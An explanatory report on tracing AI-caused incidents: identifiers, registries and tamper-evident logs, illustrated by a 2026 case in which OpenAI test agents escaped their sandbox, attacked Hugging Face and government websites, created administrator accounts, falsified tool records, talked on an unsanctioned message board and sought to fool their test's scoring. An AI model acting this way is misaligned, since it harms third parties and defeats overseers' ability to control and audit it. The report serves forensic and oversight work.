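# Tracing AI-caused incidents with persistent identifiers and tamper-evident records

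## What must investigators establish after an AI system causes harm?

In AI incident investigations, attribution means establishing which AI system took an action and on whose instructions. Police do something similar after a hit-and-run when they trace the number plate to the car's registered owner and then ask who was driving. Investigators now need to do this for AI systems because many work as agents, which are models with tools that let them run code, send messages or spend money. A model is the trained AI system itself, identified by its weights, the numbers set during training. Attribution is difficult because one model may serve thousands of companies at once, its developer may replace it the following week, and the text that triggered a harmful action may have come from a customer, a web page or another agent. Investigators faced these difficulties in earnest in 2026, after an intrusion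 at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard.

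The definition is broad, and neither it nor the accompanying reporting form requires anyone to identify the AI system involved. Seven of the form's 29 fields are compulsory. The system's name and version are optional, as is the organisation that developed or deployed it, and there is no field for the account or for the instructions the system received. Perset and colleagues designed the form to help policymakers compare incidents across countries. The gaps may matter little for that purpose, but someone trying to recover stolen money needs much more information.

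### The case of the fraudulent invoice

Suppose a furniture company uses an AI purchasing agent to pay its suppliers. Every morning the agent checks new invoices against orders and pays whatever matches, up to €50,000, without asking anyone. One day a forged invoice for €38,000 arrives by email in the name of the company's timber supplier, with a new bank account on it, and the agent pays it. Two weeks later the real supplier calls to ask for its money.

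For that payment, the scaffold, which is the software around the model, assembled the model's input: the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the text of the invoice and the list of open orders. The model responded with a tool call, which is formatted text that requests an action, in this case a transfer of €38,000 to the account on the invoice. Because a model cannot move money by itself, the scaffold read the tool call, checked the amount against the limit, passed the request to the bank and then gave the bank's confirmation to the model as new input. If the scaffold kept all of this, including any reasoning the model wrote, the company has a transcript of the run.

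To attribute the payment, an investigator has to recover four links. The model is the exact set of weights that produced the tool call. The deployment is the configured use of those weights, including the system prompt, scaffold, tools and spending limit. The account is the customer or user record under which the deployment ran. The instruction chain is the sequence of instructions, from people, documents or other agents, that led to the transfer. It might begin with the finance director, who wrote the rule about matching orders, and run through a second agent that sorts the mail and marked the invoice as checked. It might also include the invoice itself, if the forger used prompt injection, planting a sentence there for the agent to treat as an instruction.

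An investigator who establishes one link must still establish the others. For instance, the bank can see within minutes that the request carried the furniture company's key, the secret string a program uses to prove which customer it acts for. That identifies the account, but if three of the company's agents share the key, the bank's record can't show which of them sent the request, or whether a thief with a copy of the key did. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, and that only 21.9% treat agents as having identities of their own.

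Investigators may also know which model was involved without knowing the rest. If the company has only ever used one version of one developer's model, that version produced the tool call, but investigators may not yet know which of the company's agents was using it. Conversely, the company's files may show that the purchasing agent made the payment, and include its system prompt, but identify its model only by a product name under which the developer has since deployed new weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) points out that after a silent update like this, the system that caused the harm may no longer exist in the same form. Or the police may seize the forger's computer and find the invoice, including the planted sentence, and a list of two hundred companies that received it. They would then have an important part of the instruction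 chain without knowing whose agent followed it.

Otsuka and colleagues divide up the identity of AI systems in much the same way, but they add the running process to the trained model, the configured agent and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. They treat the process separately because one configuration may run as thousands of processes at the same time. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, use a similar unit called an instance, which corresponds roughly to one chat session. Two instances of the same system can behave quite differently if their users gave them different instructions or an attacker hijacked one of them. If forty copies of the purchasing agent were running on the morning of the forgery, investigators who have found the deployment still have forty runs to search.

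### Which system acted, why it acted, and who is answerable

Someone who asks what was behind the payment may want to know which system acted, why it acted as it did, or who must answer for the loss. *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (Baggili and Behzadan, 2019) lists the sequence of events, the presence of malice and the responsible party as separate things to establish. *Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020) puts two of the questions in its subtitle: "Did the Artificial Intelligence System Do It? Why?" In practice, these questions still get mixed. The OECD form has a single field for how the AI system relates to the incident, and a person could truthfully tick "direct cause", "human error" and "failure to comply with legal frameworks" for the invoice.

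The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. Establishing which system acted may therefore identify only the product, leaving open which model weights and settings it used.

Investigators may know which AI product failed without knowing why. In 2025 security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the agent give away confidential data without any action by the user. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examined the cause using public information. The scaffold had let malicious text in and confidential text out, and the agent had access to an inbox to which strangers could send instructions. But the public information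 did not show why the model had followed the hidden command. It may have failed to distinguish the command from the user's request, or it may have made the distinction and complied anyway. To tell which, an investigator would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the documentation of Microsoft's defences, none of which the public advisories contained.

Access to an AI system helps investigators but does not guarantee an answer. When OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made its GPT-4o model flatter users, the company knew the model and had made every change itself, yet it still presented its explanation as a hypothesis. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an invented case similar to the invoice one, in which a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorised transaction. Poisoned training data, a corrupted document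 store, prompt injection, a model update or a weak check on the payment tool could each explain it. The developer, which has the weights and training data, traces the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm has only its logs, prompts and stored documents, and reaches a medium-confidence finding about what happened on its side. A regulator who sees only outputs can show that the behaviour was systematic, but cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or its inputs.

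Law, contract and duty determine who is answerable, and an investigator cannot establish this from a log alone. AI agents are not legal persons, so the answerable party must be a human being or an organisation, and there may be several. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that tying an agent to a legal identity is useful even when that person or firm is only partly responsible, for example when the employee who used the agent shares responsibility with the managers who reviewed its actions and the corporation that employs them. The furniture company might have to absorb the loss under its contract with the bank, whatever caused the agent to make the payment. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents.

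*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes a scheme for governing AI identities that would assign every system an accountable human owner in advance. The furniture company would then know whom to contact. But the owner's name wouldn't show that the owner's agent made the payment, and the owner may not have known about the instructions that led to it. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, see this gap between what an agent did and what its user requested, knew or intended as the central problem.

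### An identifier, a registry and a record

To trace a car, the police need a plate on the car, a register that links the plate to an owner, and a note or photograph that places the plate at the scene. Tracing an AI agent requires the same three things. A persistent identifier is a name that stays with one thing over time so that people can look it up later. A registry is the set of records that links the identifier to an owner, maker or user. The record of events must include the identifier or something an investigator can match to it.

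Suppose the company's scaffold stamps each payment request with the number D-417. The company's registry lists D-417 as the purchasing agent and gives its model version, its system prompt and the employee in charge of it. The bank's log contains a transfer of €38,000 at 09:14 with D-417 in the reference field. An investigator can trace the transfer to the deployment in two steps, by reading the number in the log and looking it up in the registry. If the scaffold doesn't add the number, or the bank discards the reference field, the investigator can tell from the log only that somebody with the company's key made the transfer, and can't match it to an agent in the registry. If there is no registry, the investigator has the number but can't tell which deployment it refers to.

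OpenAI users, for example, can include a conversation ID when they report a problem. Ezell and colleagues describe how the company can use this ID to find the activity logs for that conversation. The ID is useful because OpenAI also holds the registry and the record. A journalist or police officer with the same ID could do nothing with it without OpenAI's help.

Most of the identifiers that AI systems already have were not designed for tracing incidents. *IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, describes their limits. A user account separates one person's activity from another's, but does not distinguish between agents belonging to the same person. The token that a program presents to an online service usually represents a user or a device, and does not identify the same agent at a different service. A request can include the AI system's name, but any attacker can copy a name. The paper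 proposes giving each instance an identifier linked to whatever information an investigator or a business partner might need, much as an aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance and incident history. The scheme depends on cooperation because, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, agent IDs are useful only if other parties can recognise them.

### What a log, a hash and a signature can show

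A log is a file in which software records events, usually with the time of each. A transcript is a log of one agent run, and it is likely to be an investigator's best evidence about the instruction chain if it holds the right fields. Gruber and Hilgert tested this on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They installed it on a virtual computer, carried out one action at a time and compared copies of the disk from before and after each action. The session transcripts were the richest traces they found because they contained the conversation, reasoning and tool calls. An OpenClaw session can last a long time and contain many runs, so an investigator has to find the relevant one.

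Transcripts are imperfect evidence because the reasoning a model writes down does not always match the process that produced its action, as Ezell and colleagues caution. An investigator also cannot check a transcript by running the agent again, because the same inputs can produce different traces. A better check is to compare the transcript with a log kept by another party. If the bank recorded a transfer that has no matching tool call in the transcript, then either the transcript has a gap or someone else used the agent's key.

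Investigators must also establish whether anyone has edited the file. A hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from data, can help them check. If the company hashed the forged invoice on the day it arrived, it can hash the file again months later and compare the two results, which will differ if even a comma has changed. The comparison won't reveal an edit by someone who could also replace the stored hash.

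A digital signature makes that substitution harder. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the secret key to compute a code from the data, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this data. The signature does not prove that the data is true or show whether a thief used the key. As Chan and colleagues discuss in *IDs for AI Systems*, a signature stops an attacker from inventing an ID in another's name, but the attacker may still attach a genuine ID to a different agent.

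Records with these protections are tamper-evident, so an investigator can detect later changes. They are not tamper-proof, because hashes and signatures cannot prevent those changes. An employee who controls the company's server can still delete the transcript. A tamper-evident log can also be incomplete, meaning that it lacks some relevant events. If the scaffold never recorded the message from the mail-sorting agent, a valid signature on the rest of the log will not recover it. *Who Governs the Machine?* rightly calls for audit records that are both complete and tamper-evident.

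The separate parts are old and well understood, but combining them for agents is recent. In November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed proposals for verifiable agent identities, identifiers for single instances, and permission systems with auditable logs in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*. They judged all of these to be in early development and thought it too soon to tell whether they would prove "effective or practical at scale". Little had changed by April 2026. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines that bear on agent identity and rated one ready for production, a method for identifying running processes. None of the ten could verify a delegation that passes through several agents, which the furniture company would need if the mail-sorting agent had told the purchasing agent to pay.

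## How were misbehaving agents traced in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of the safeguards used in its commercial products. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done but did not know whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI did not know where its agents had gone. The two companies connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, a week after it ended.

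### Connecting the intrusion to OpenAI

The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. By then the company had shut the intruder out and collected a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff had a fair idea of the scaffold, which looked like an adapted security research framework and ran across many short-lived sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents execute code. They did not know which model it used, but thought it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Both guesses were wrong, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released, and the others on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. Even an investigator with samples from every public model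 would have had none from the research model to compare against.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer. OpenAI had read about the intrusion and wanted to know whether the intruder had reached any of its data.

Two days later, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about unusual requests involving Artifactory, a server from which its research agents fetch software packages. Responders linked the requests to an ExploitGym run but did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the activity behind the alert as a series of actions against its own infrastructure, separate from the Hugging Face intrusion and carried out partly by agents running on a different internal model. Without this activity, OpenAI might have taken longer to investigate.

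On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face found that their incidents were connected. While following up the alert, responders examined an account at an outside storage service where the agents had kept files. The account belonged to a customer whose credential had leaked. The files included credentials for Hugging Face, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because an intruder had stolen them. It added that its investigators had also found the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

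These clues differ in strength. Many people can obtain a leaked credential, and the agents themselves had found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. OpenAI therefore treats the two shared credentials as evidence only that both companies may have been investigating the same incident. The storage account that appeared in both investigations is stronger evidence, and the hostname belonged to a server that OpenAI ran.

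None of the clues identified an agent. The credentials belonged to Hugging Face and its users, the storage account to a bystander, and the hostname to a server that many agents used. Together they led to OpenAI's research environment, and OpenAI then had to search its records for the model, the run and the instructions. Those records could serve as a registry, but Hugging Face had no agent number to ask about, such as the purchasing agent's D-417. The companies found the strings they had in common only because OpenAI called about something else.

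OpenAI had traced agents much faster inside its own network. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. By contrast, the match came nine days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The delay mattered because agents were still working in OpenAI's systems. On 20 July responders disabled 311 package repositories that agents had been using to exchange messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

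An identifier might not have solved the problem. The agents reached Hugging Face through someone else's sandbox and used other people's credentials, so an identifier attached to their traffic as it left OpenAI would have had to stay attached through that other sandbox. OpenAI lists "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions" among the risks that its own sandbox controls were supposed to address. The agents got around those controls, and an identifier that depends on OpenAI's sandbox can fail when the sandbox does.

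### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline of the intrusion on 27 July. The company recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July.

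The best evidence came from the outside sandbox that the agents were using as a base. Hugging Face staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while they were trying to stop the intrusion. These logs showed the commands the agents had issued, and Hugging Face compared them with its own platform logs, which showed what had happened on its side. Much of the material was encrypted, and the investigators deciphered most of it with the help of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. They had first tried commercial models for the analysis, but those models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands.

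An action recorded in both the sender's and the receiver's logs is about as well documented as an investigator could hope for. But Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover, and it was lucky to get the sandbox logs at all. A victim with only its own logs would have known much less about what the intruder was trying to do.

It was also hard to tell from the logs how many agents took part. Hugging Face's summary refers to "the agent" throughout, though this may only be shorthand, since the company's first disclosure had mentioned a swarm. The number, roughly 700, became clear only when outside researchers read OpenAI's transcripts.

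### Tracing messages back to their authors

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August, under an agreement that let OpenAI redact non-public information. Their findings appeared in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning, and a copy of the messages agents had left one another on the Artifactory server. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. The researchers estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

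The server was little help in establishing who had written what. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one Artifactory credential by design, so a login with it showed only that one of them had connected. OpenAI withdrew the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, after agents had used it to gain administrator access. But on the message board that agents set up two days later, the only sign of authorship was whatever name the author had typed.

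Agents chose these names themselves. One called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, and a later agent with the same task called itself PHASEONE with a different ending. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" was the name of a phase in a joint project. The researchers were also unsure whether each name always belonged to one agent. They could check this only by searching the transcripts for the point where an agent posted a given message, and they found that most names did.

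To test this tracing, the researchers drew 100 messages at random and had an AI system look for the author of each. It found the exact tool call that sent the message for 93 of them. For six more, it found an agent that had probably written the message or a script that had sent it, but not the action itself. (The table lists seven of these, so one of the counts must be off.) A few messages were sent after their author's transcript ended. Two others came from an agent whose container, the isolated environment it ran in, had been reset, wiping its recent history. The agent later found its own messages and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them.

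The sample also tested whether the set of transcripts was complete. Transcripts alone can't show how many are missing, but the message board was a second record of the same events, so a message that couldn't be matched to an agent pointed to a gap. An earlier sample had revealed a large gap. The researchers then had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they could identify who wrote only three of 15 sampled messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI tried the same with about 300 such messages and traced a quarter of them. It then provided a much larger set, containing every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the message board. METR concluded that this set included transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts covered only a little over 90% of the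 activity itself.

The gap between those two figures comes mainly from resets and transcripts that stop too early. The researchers estimate that resets erased 3–4% of what the agents did after they discovered the board. Other losses are unexplained, and METR does not know why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Some agents also passed files to each other through other services, which the copy of the board does not cover.

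### Estimating when each action happened

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the researchers that it couldn't reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. Their absence was a serious obstacle to putting the actions of 1,200 agents in order or matching them with Hugging Face's logs.

The researchers estimated when each step happened from the places where an agent had seen the time, for example because it had asked its computer for the date or received a web page with a time on it. They assumed that the steps between two such readings were evenly spaced. If an agent saw the time at 09:00 and again twenty steps later at 09:10, they put the fifth step at 09:02:30. Many of these readings existed only because the agents had obtained internet access that they weren't supposed to have.

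METR checked the method by hiding known times one at a time and estimating each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and a time is easiest to estimate when its neighbours are close. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

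Timestamps accurate to within a few minutes are enough for most purposes, but they may not show which of two agents did something first when hundreds were copying one another. The researchers found three agents that seemed to have falsified tool records before the agent whose version the others adopted, and they mention inaccurate timestamps as one possible explanation.

### What the agents were told to do, and why they did it

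The agents' original instructions were to exploit one particular flaw in a piece of test software and to use no other route. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face. But once an agent had found the message board, it also received requests and assignments from other agents. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and recipients often passed parts of them on. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with this one. The chain of instructions behind a single command on a Hugging Face server could therefore run from an OpenAI employee's prompt through several agents, each with its own transcript, and a gap in any of those transcripts would break the chain.

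Investigators also disagree about what the agents were after. Hugging Face inferred from the outside that they wanted to steal the solutions to the test, and OpenAI gives much the same account. METR thinks they were mainly looking for clues to how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring program. Many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, an AI classifier found that 97 were interested in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or earlier attempts. It judged the scoring program to be the main motive for about 60, though the researchers had no time to check its work carefully. I would not put much weight on the exact split, and METR's reading seems better supported only because it rests on the agents' reasoning at the time.

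The researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of its write-ups did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR noticed no outright lies but says it might have missed them.

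### Falsified tool records

METR found that agents had falsified some of the tool records in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements cover different things, so they don't contradict each other.

METR found that some of the transcripts it was given contain tool calls or outputs that do not match what happened. The cases it found were small, obvious tests, and it says it may have missed subtler ones. OpenAI's statement covers only the attempts that OpenAI noticed, and only the logs that its graders and monitors use.

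Both can be true, because an unaltered log can still be wrong. If somebody fed the furniture company's scaffold a forged confirmation from the bank, the transcript would contain the forgery word for word, without anyone having edited it. OpenAI may mean that nobody changed its monitors' logs after the event, or that these logs record the agents' actions at some point the agents couldn't reach. But if the monitors read the same transcripts as METR, they read some false entries too. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

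Agents also tried to rewrite existing entries. They could edit some log files inside their own containers, but this didn't affect the transcripts, which OpenAI produced by a separate mechanism that the agents couldn't reach. METR found no successful rewriting up to 13 July, where its investigation stopped. By 19 July agents had gained much wider access to OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI didn't copy the message board until 20 July. The researchers think it unlikely that agents had changed the board in any way that mattered, though they can't rule it out.

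### Agents seen only from outside

People who come across a misbehaving agent on the open web usually have no transcripts and no company to ask. In September and October 2026, several groups tried to identify agents from traces they had left on public services. One was urlquery.net, which opens a web address on a user's behalf and publishes a report of what it found. Agents had been using it to reach pages their own environments blocked, and the reports stayed online.

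*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published on 23 September by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes tens of thousands of such requests. Most look like attempts to answer ordinary research questions. On three occasions, agents that couldn't get the data they were looking for tried to hack the site that held it. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency.

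The researchers linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian agency to OpenAI through another group of agents, which had been exchanging messages on a public wiki and which OpenAI had already confirmed were its own. The requests on urlquery.net had the same targets as the wiki agents, used similar tactics and took place at about the same time. A broader stream of similar requests, which had begun in April, collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity. This timing is probably the strongest evidence, because two unrelated groups of agents might look for the same public statistics but would have less reason to stop together.

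Cable and colleagues do not make this link for the New Mexico case. They have higher confidence in their evidence on activity from 6 March 2026 onwards, and only moderate confidence in their evidence on some simpler requests from November 2025, which may have come from different agents.

On the day the report came out, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues think these intrusions likely included the Australian incident they had found. They had seen no sign that the hacking attempts succeeded, but had warned that the public traces were incomplete.

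A week later the same team turned to requests preserved by Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June. Over 10,000 of them carried a tag that began with the letters "oai". Anyone can add those letters to a web address, so they do not prove that the requests came from OpenAI. The digits that follow seem to be a time. In the researchers' example, they correspond to 08:03:28 UTC on 17 June in the standard format computers use for time, 17 seconds before the archive's own timestamp. The tag therefore probably recorded when a request was made, and it did not identify an individual agent.

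The requests showed what the agents were working on. Nearly all the tagged requests matched one question about school counsellors and race-related bullying in four states. The question comes from DeepSearchQA, a benchmark published by Google. An investigator can learn a good deal from this about the agents' instructions but little about their operator, since any developer can test its agents on a public benchmark.

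The same report covers 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, of which 13 contained attempted attacks. The agents were looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute this case to OpenAI, although the methods and timing resembled those of agents they had attributed to the company. The resemblance was weaker evidence than in the Australian case, where OpenAI had already confirmed a group of agents with the same target.

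The security company Asymmetric Security started from the reports that the agents were OpenAI's and spent 48 hours using only public data to find out what else the agents had done (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026, *Rogue Agents Investigation*). The investigators found that agents had reached several websites' test systems, including one at the Australian agency, and that some of these systems returned data. As far as they know, all of that data was public anyway. But some records were erased or inaccessible, so they could not rule out that agents had seen something sensitive. Only OpenAI or the websites' owners would have the logs to settle that.

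For some agents, nobody has published even a probable operator. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* marks two cases from October 2026 "Model and operator unknown". In one, agents searched five archives of historical newspapers. In the other, agents analysed a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner to answer a question from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. The summary of a third case names the models, which include versions of MiniMax, GLM and Grok, but not who was running them.

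### Asking the agents themselves

The group behind the website swarmcha.se was, unusually, able to question agents while they were still running. In *We found a Chinese fleet*, Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) describe agents that tried more than 2,600 times to extract data from the Chinese map service Amap between 28 September and 8 October. They call the agents a fleet rather than a swarm because they found no evidence that the agents were coordinating with one another.

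The agents' code ran in a sandbox on Tencent's cloud. Eicher and colleagues consider the sandbox consistent with the infrastructure of Hunyuan, Tencent's family of AI models, and the agents' calendars suggested an East Asian time zone. These details are decent evidence of where the agents ran but weaker evidence of who ran them, because cloud companies rent their machines to others. They also do not establish which model the agents used.

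On 4 October, while the fleet was still active, the group published a preliminary report. An agent soon left a message suggesting that the agents had found it. The researchers then added text to the report, invisible to human readers, inviting agents to use a service that would fetch data for them. On 7 October they asked one of the agents that responded which model it was. It replied that it was an automated research agent checking a fact about a tourist site, but did not name a model. They then asked about its environment, and it said it was running in a Tencent sandbox but declined to give further technical details for security reasons.

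The mention of Tencent agrees with the other evidence but may not be independent of it. The invitation was part of a report about these agents, so an agent that answered it could have been repeating what it read there.

Other agents in the fleet sometimes called themselves Claude, the name of Anthropic's models. Eicher and colleagues think these agents were probably mistaken. A model generates its name from its training and the text in its context, rather than looking it up. A model trained on many conversations with Claude may call itself Claude, and an operator can put any name in the system prompt. Investigators who believed these agents might have gone to Anthropic about agents running in a Tencent sandbox. Even a correct name would have identified only the model's developer, and investigators would still have needed to find out who was running the agents.

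The agents on OpenAI's message board also couldn't reliably tell who had written a message. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name, triggering an action that nobody wanted. Another had noted in its reasoning that "names can be posted by anyone". Some agents then began to sign their messages. By METR's count, 19 agents had published keys by the end of the day, and there were 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name with that key, but nothing tied the key to a particular run or model. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

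## What have serial numbers on cars and guns achieved, and how are they evaded?

The agents on OpenAI's message board named themselves, and nobody recorded which name belonged to which run. By contrast, makers of cars and guns number each product before selling it, and dealers, rental companies or public agencies then record who took it away. US police have used these numbers to find the men behind two major bombings, and they submit hundreds of thousands of guns for tracing every year. Criminals evade the numbers by removing them, putting a valid number on a different car, having someone else sign for the purchase, or using a gun that never had a number.

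### The 17 characters of a vehicle number

A vehicle identification number, or VIN, is the code on a small plate or label that people can read through a car's windscreen. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2016), requires 17 characters. Its stated aims are to make information about vehicles easier to retrieve and recalls more accurate. The made-up number 1M8GDM9AXKP042788 breaks down like this:

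| Position | Characters | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1M8 | Manufacturer and type of vehicle (an initial 1 stands for the United States) |
| 4–8 | GDM9A | Features such as the body and engine |
| 9 | X | Check digit, calculated from the other 16 characters |
| 10 | K | Model year |
| 11 | P | Factory |
| 12–17 | 042788 | Place in the production sequence |

The year codes repeat every 30 years, so K can mean 1989 or 2019. On cars and light trucks, the seventh character is a digit for model years up to 2009 and a letter from 2010 on. Here it is 9, so if the number belongs to a car, the model year is 1989.

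Each manufacturer chooses its own codes for the features, but it must send NHTSA the key to them, normally at least 60 days before the first vehicle goes on sale. SAE International, an engineering association, assigns the manufacturer codes so that two companies don't issue the same number by accident. No two vehicles made within 60 years of each other may share a number. A company that makes fewer than 1,000 vehicles of a type a year gets a 9 as its third character, and positions 12 to 14 then complete its code. The letters I, O and Q never appear, because people confuse them with 1 and 0.

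### What the check digit catches

The check digit protects against copying errors. To calculate it, the manufacturer converts each letter to a number using a fixed table, multiplies each value by a weight that depends on its position (zero for the check digit itself), adds the products and divides the total by 11. The remainder is the check digit, with X standing for 10.

| Position | Character | Value | Weight | Product |
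|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | M | 4 | 7 | 28 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| 4 | G | 7 | 5 | 35 |
| 5 | D | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | M | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 7 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| 8 | A | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | X | – | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | K | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 11 | P | 7 | 8 | 56 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 13 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 14 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 15 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| 17 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 16 |

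The products add up to 351, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11, so the check digit is X. If a clerk mistypes the ending as 042778, the second-last product falls from 24 to 21, the total becomes 348 and the remainder becomes 7. That doesn't match the X in the number, so a computer that runs the check will reject it.

Because 11 is prime, changing any single character to one with a different value always produces a mismatch. The check misses an error that replaces a character with another of the same value, such as J with 1. It can also help recover an illegible digit. If the 2 in 042788 could not be read, the other products would add up to 341, which is 31 × 11. The missing digit times its weight of 5 would then have to leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 11, and only 2 does.

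The check digit doesn't protect against fraud, because anyone can calculate it. NHTSA has a public checker that detects a wrong check digit and displays the corrected number. A digital signature, which requires a secret key, would be much harder to forge.

### Tracing the vehicles used in two bombings

On 26 February 1993 a bomb in a rented van exploded in the parking garage under the World Trade Center in New York and killed six people. Two days later investigators found pieces of a vehicle that had evidently been blown apart from the inside. Two of the pieces carried a vehicle identification number, which the FBI traced to a rental agency in Jersey City, according to the 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *1993 World Trade Center Bombing Investigation*. The FBI's *First Strike* (2008) adds that the number matched a van reported stolen the day before the attack.

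Mohammad Salameh had rented the van in his own name, according to the History channel's *World Trade Center*. The FBI arrested him on 4 March when he came back for his $400 deposit. He probably returned because the bombers thought the explosion had left nothing to trace, according to the 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *The Twisted Hunk of Metal that Helped Bring the 1993 WTC Bombers to Justice*.

On the morning of 19 April 1995, a truck bomb destroyed much of a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. The truck's rear axle housing, which carried part of a vehicle identification number (VIN), landed about 575 feet from the crater. The Oklahoma County Grand Jury's *Final Report* (1998) puts its discovery at about 11:30 that morning, though the FBI's *Oklahoma City Bombing* dates it to the next day. The National Insurance Crime Bureau, an insurance industry body, matched the number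 to a Ryder truck rented in Junction City, Kansas, according to the Oklahoma City National Memorial & Museum's *Rear Axle Housing with Partial VIN*. The customer had rented it under the false name Robert D. Kling, using a forged South Dakota driving licence, according to The New York Times' *Just Before He Was to Be Freed Prime Bombing Suspect Is Identified* (1995).

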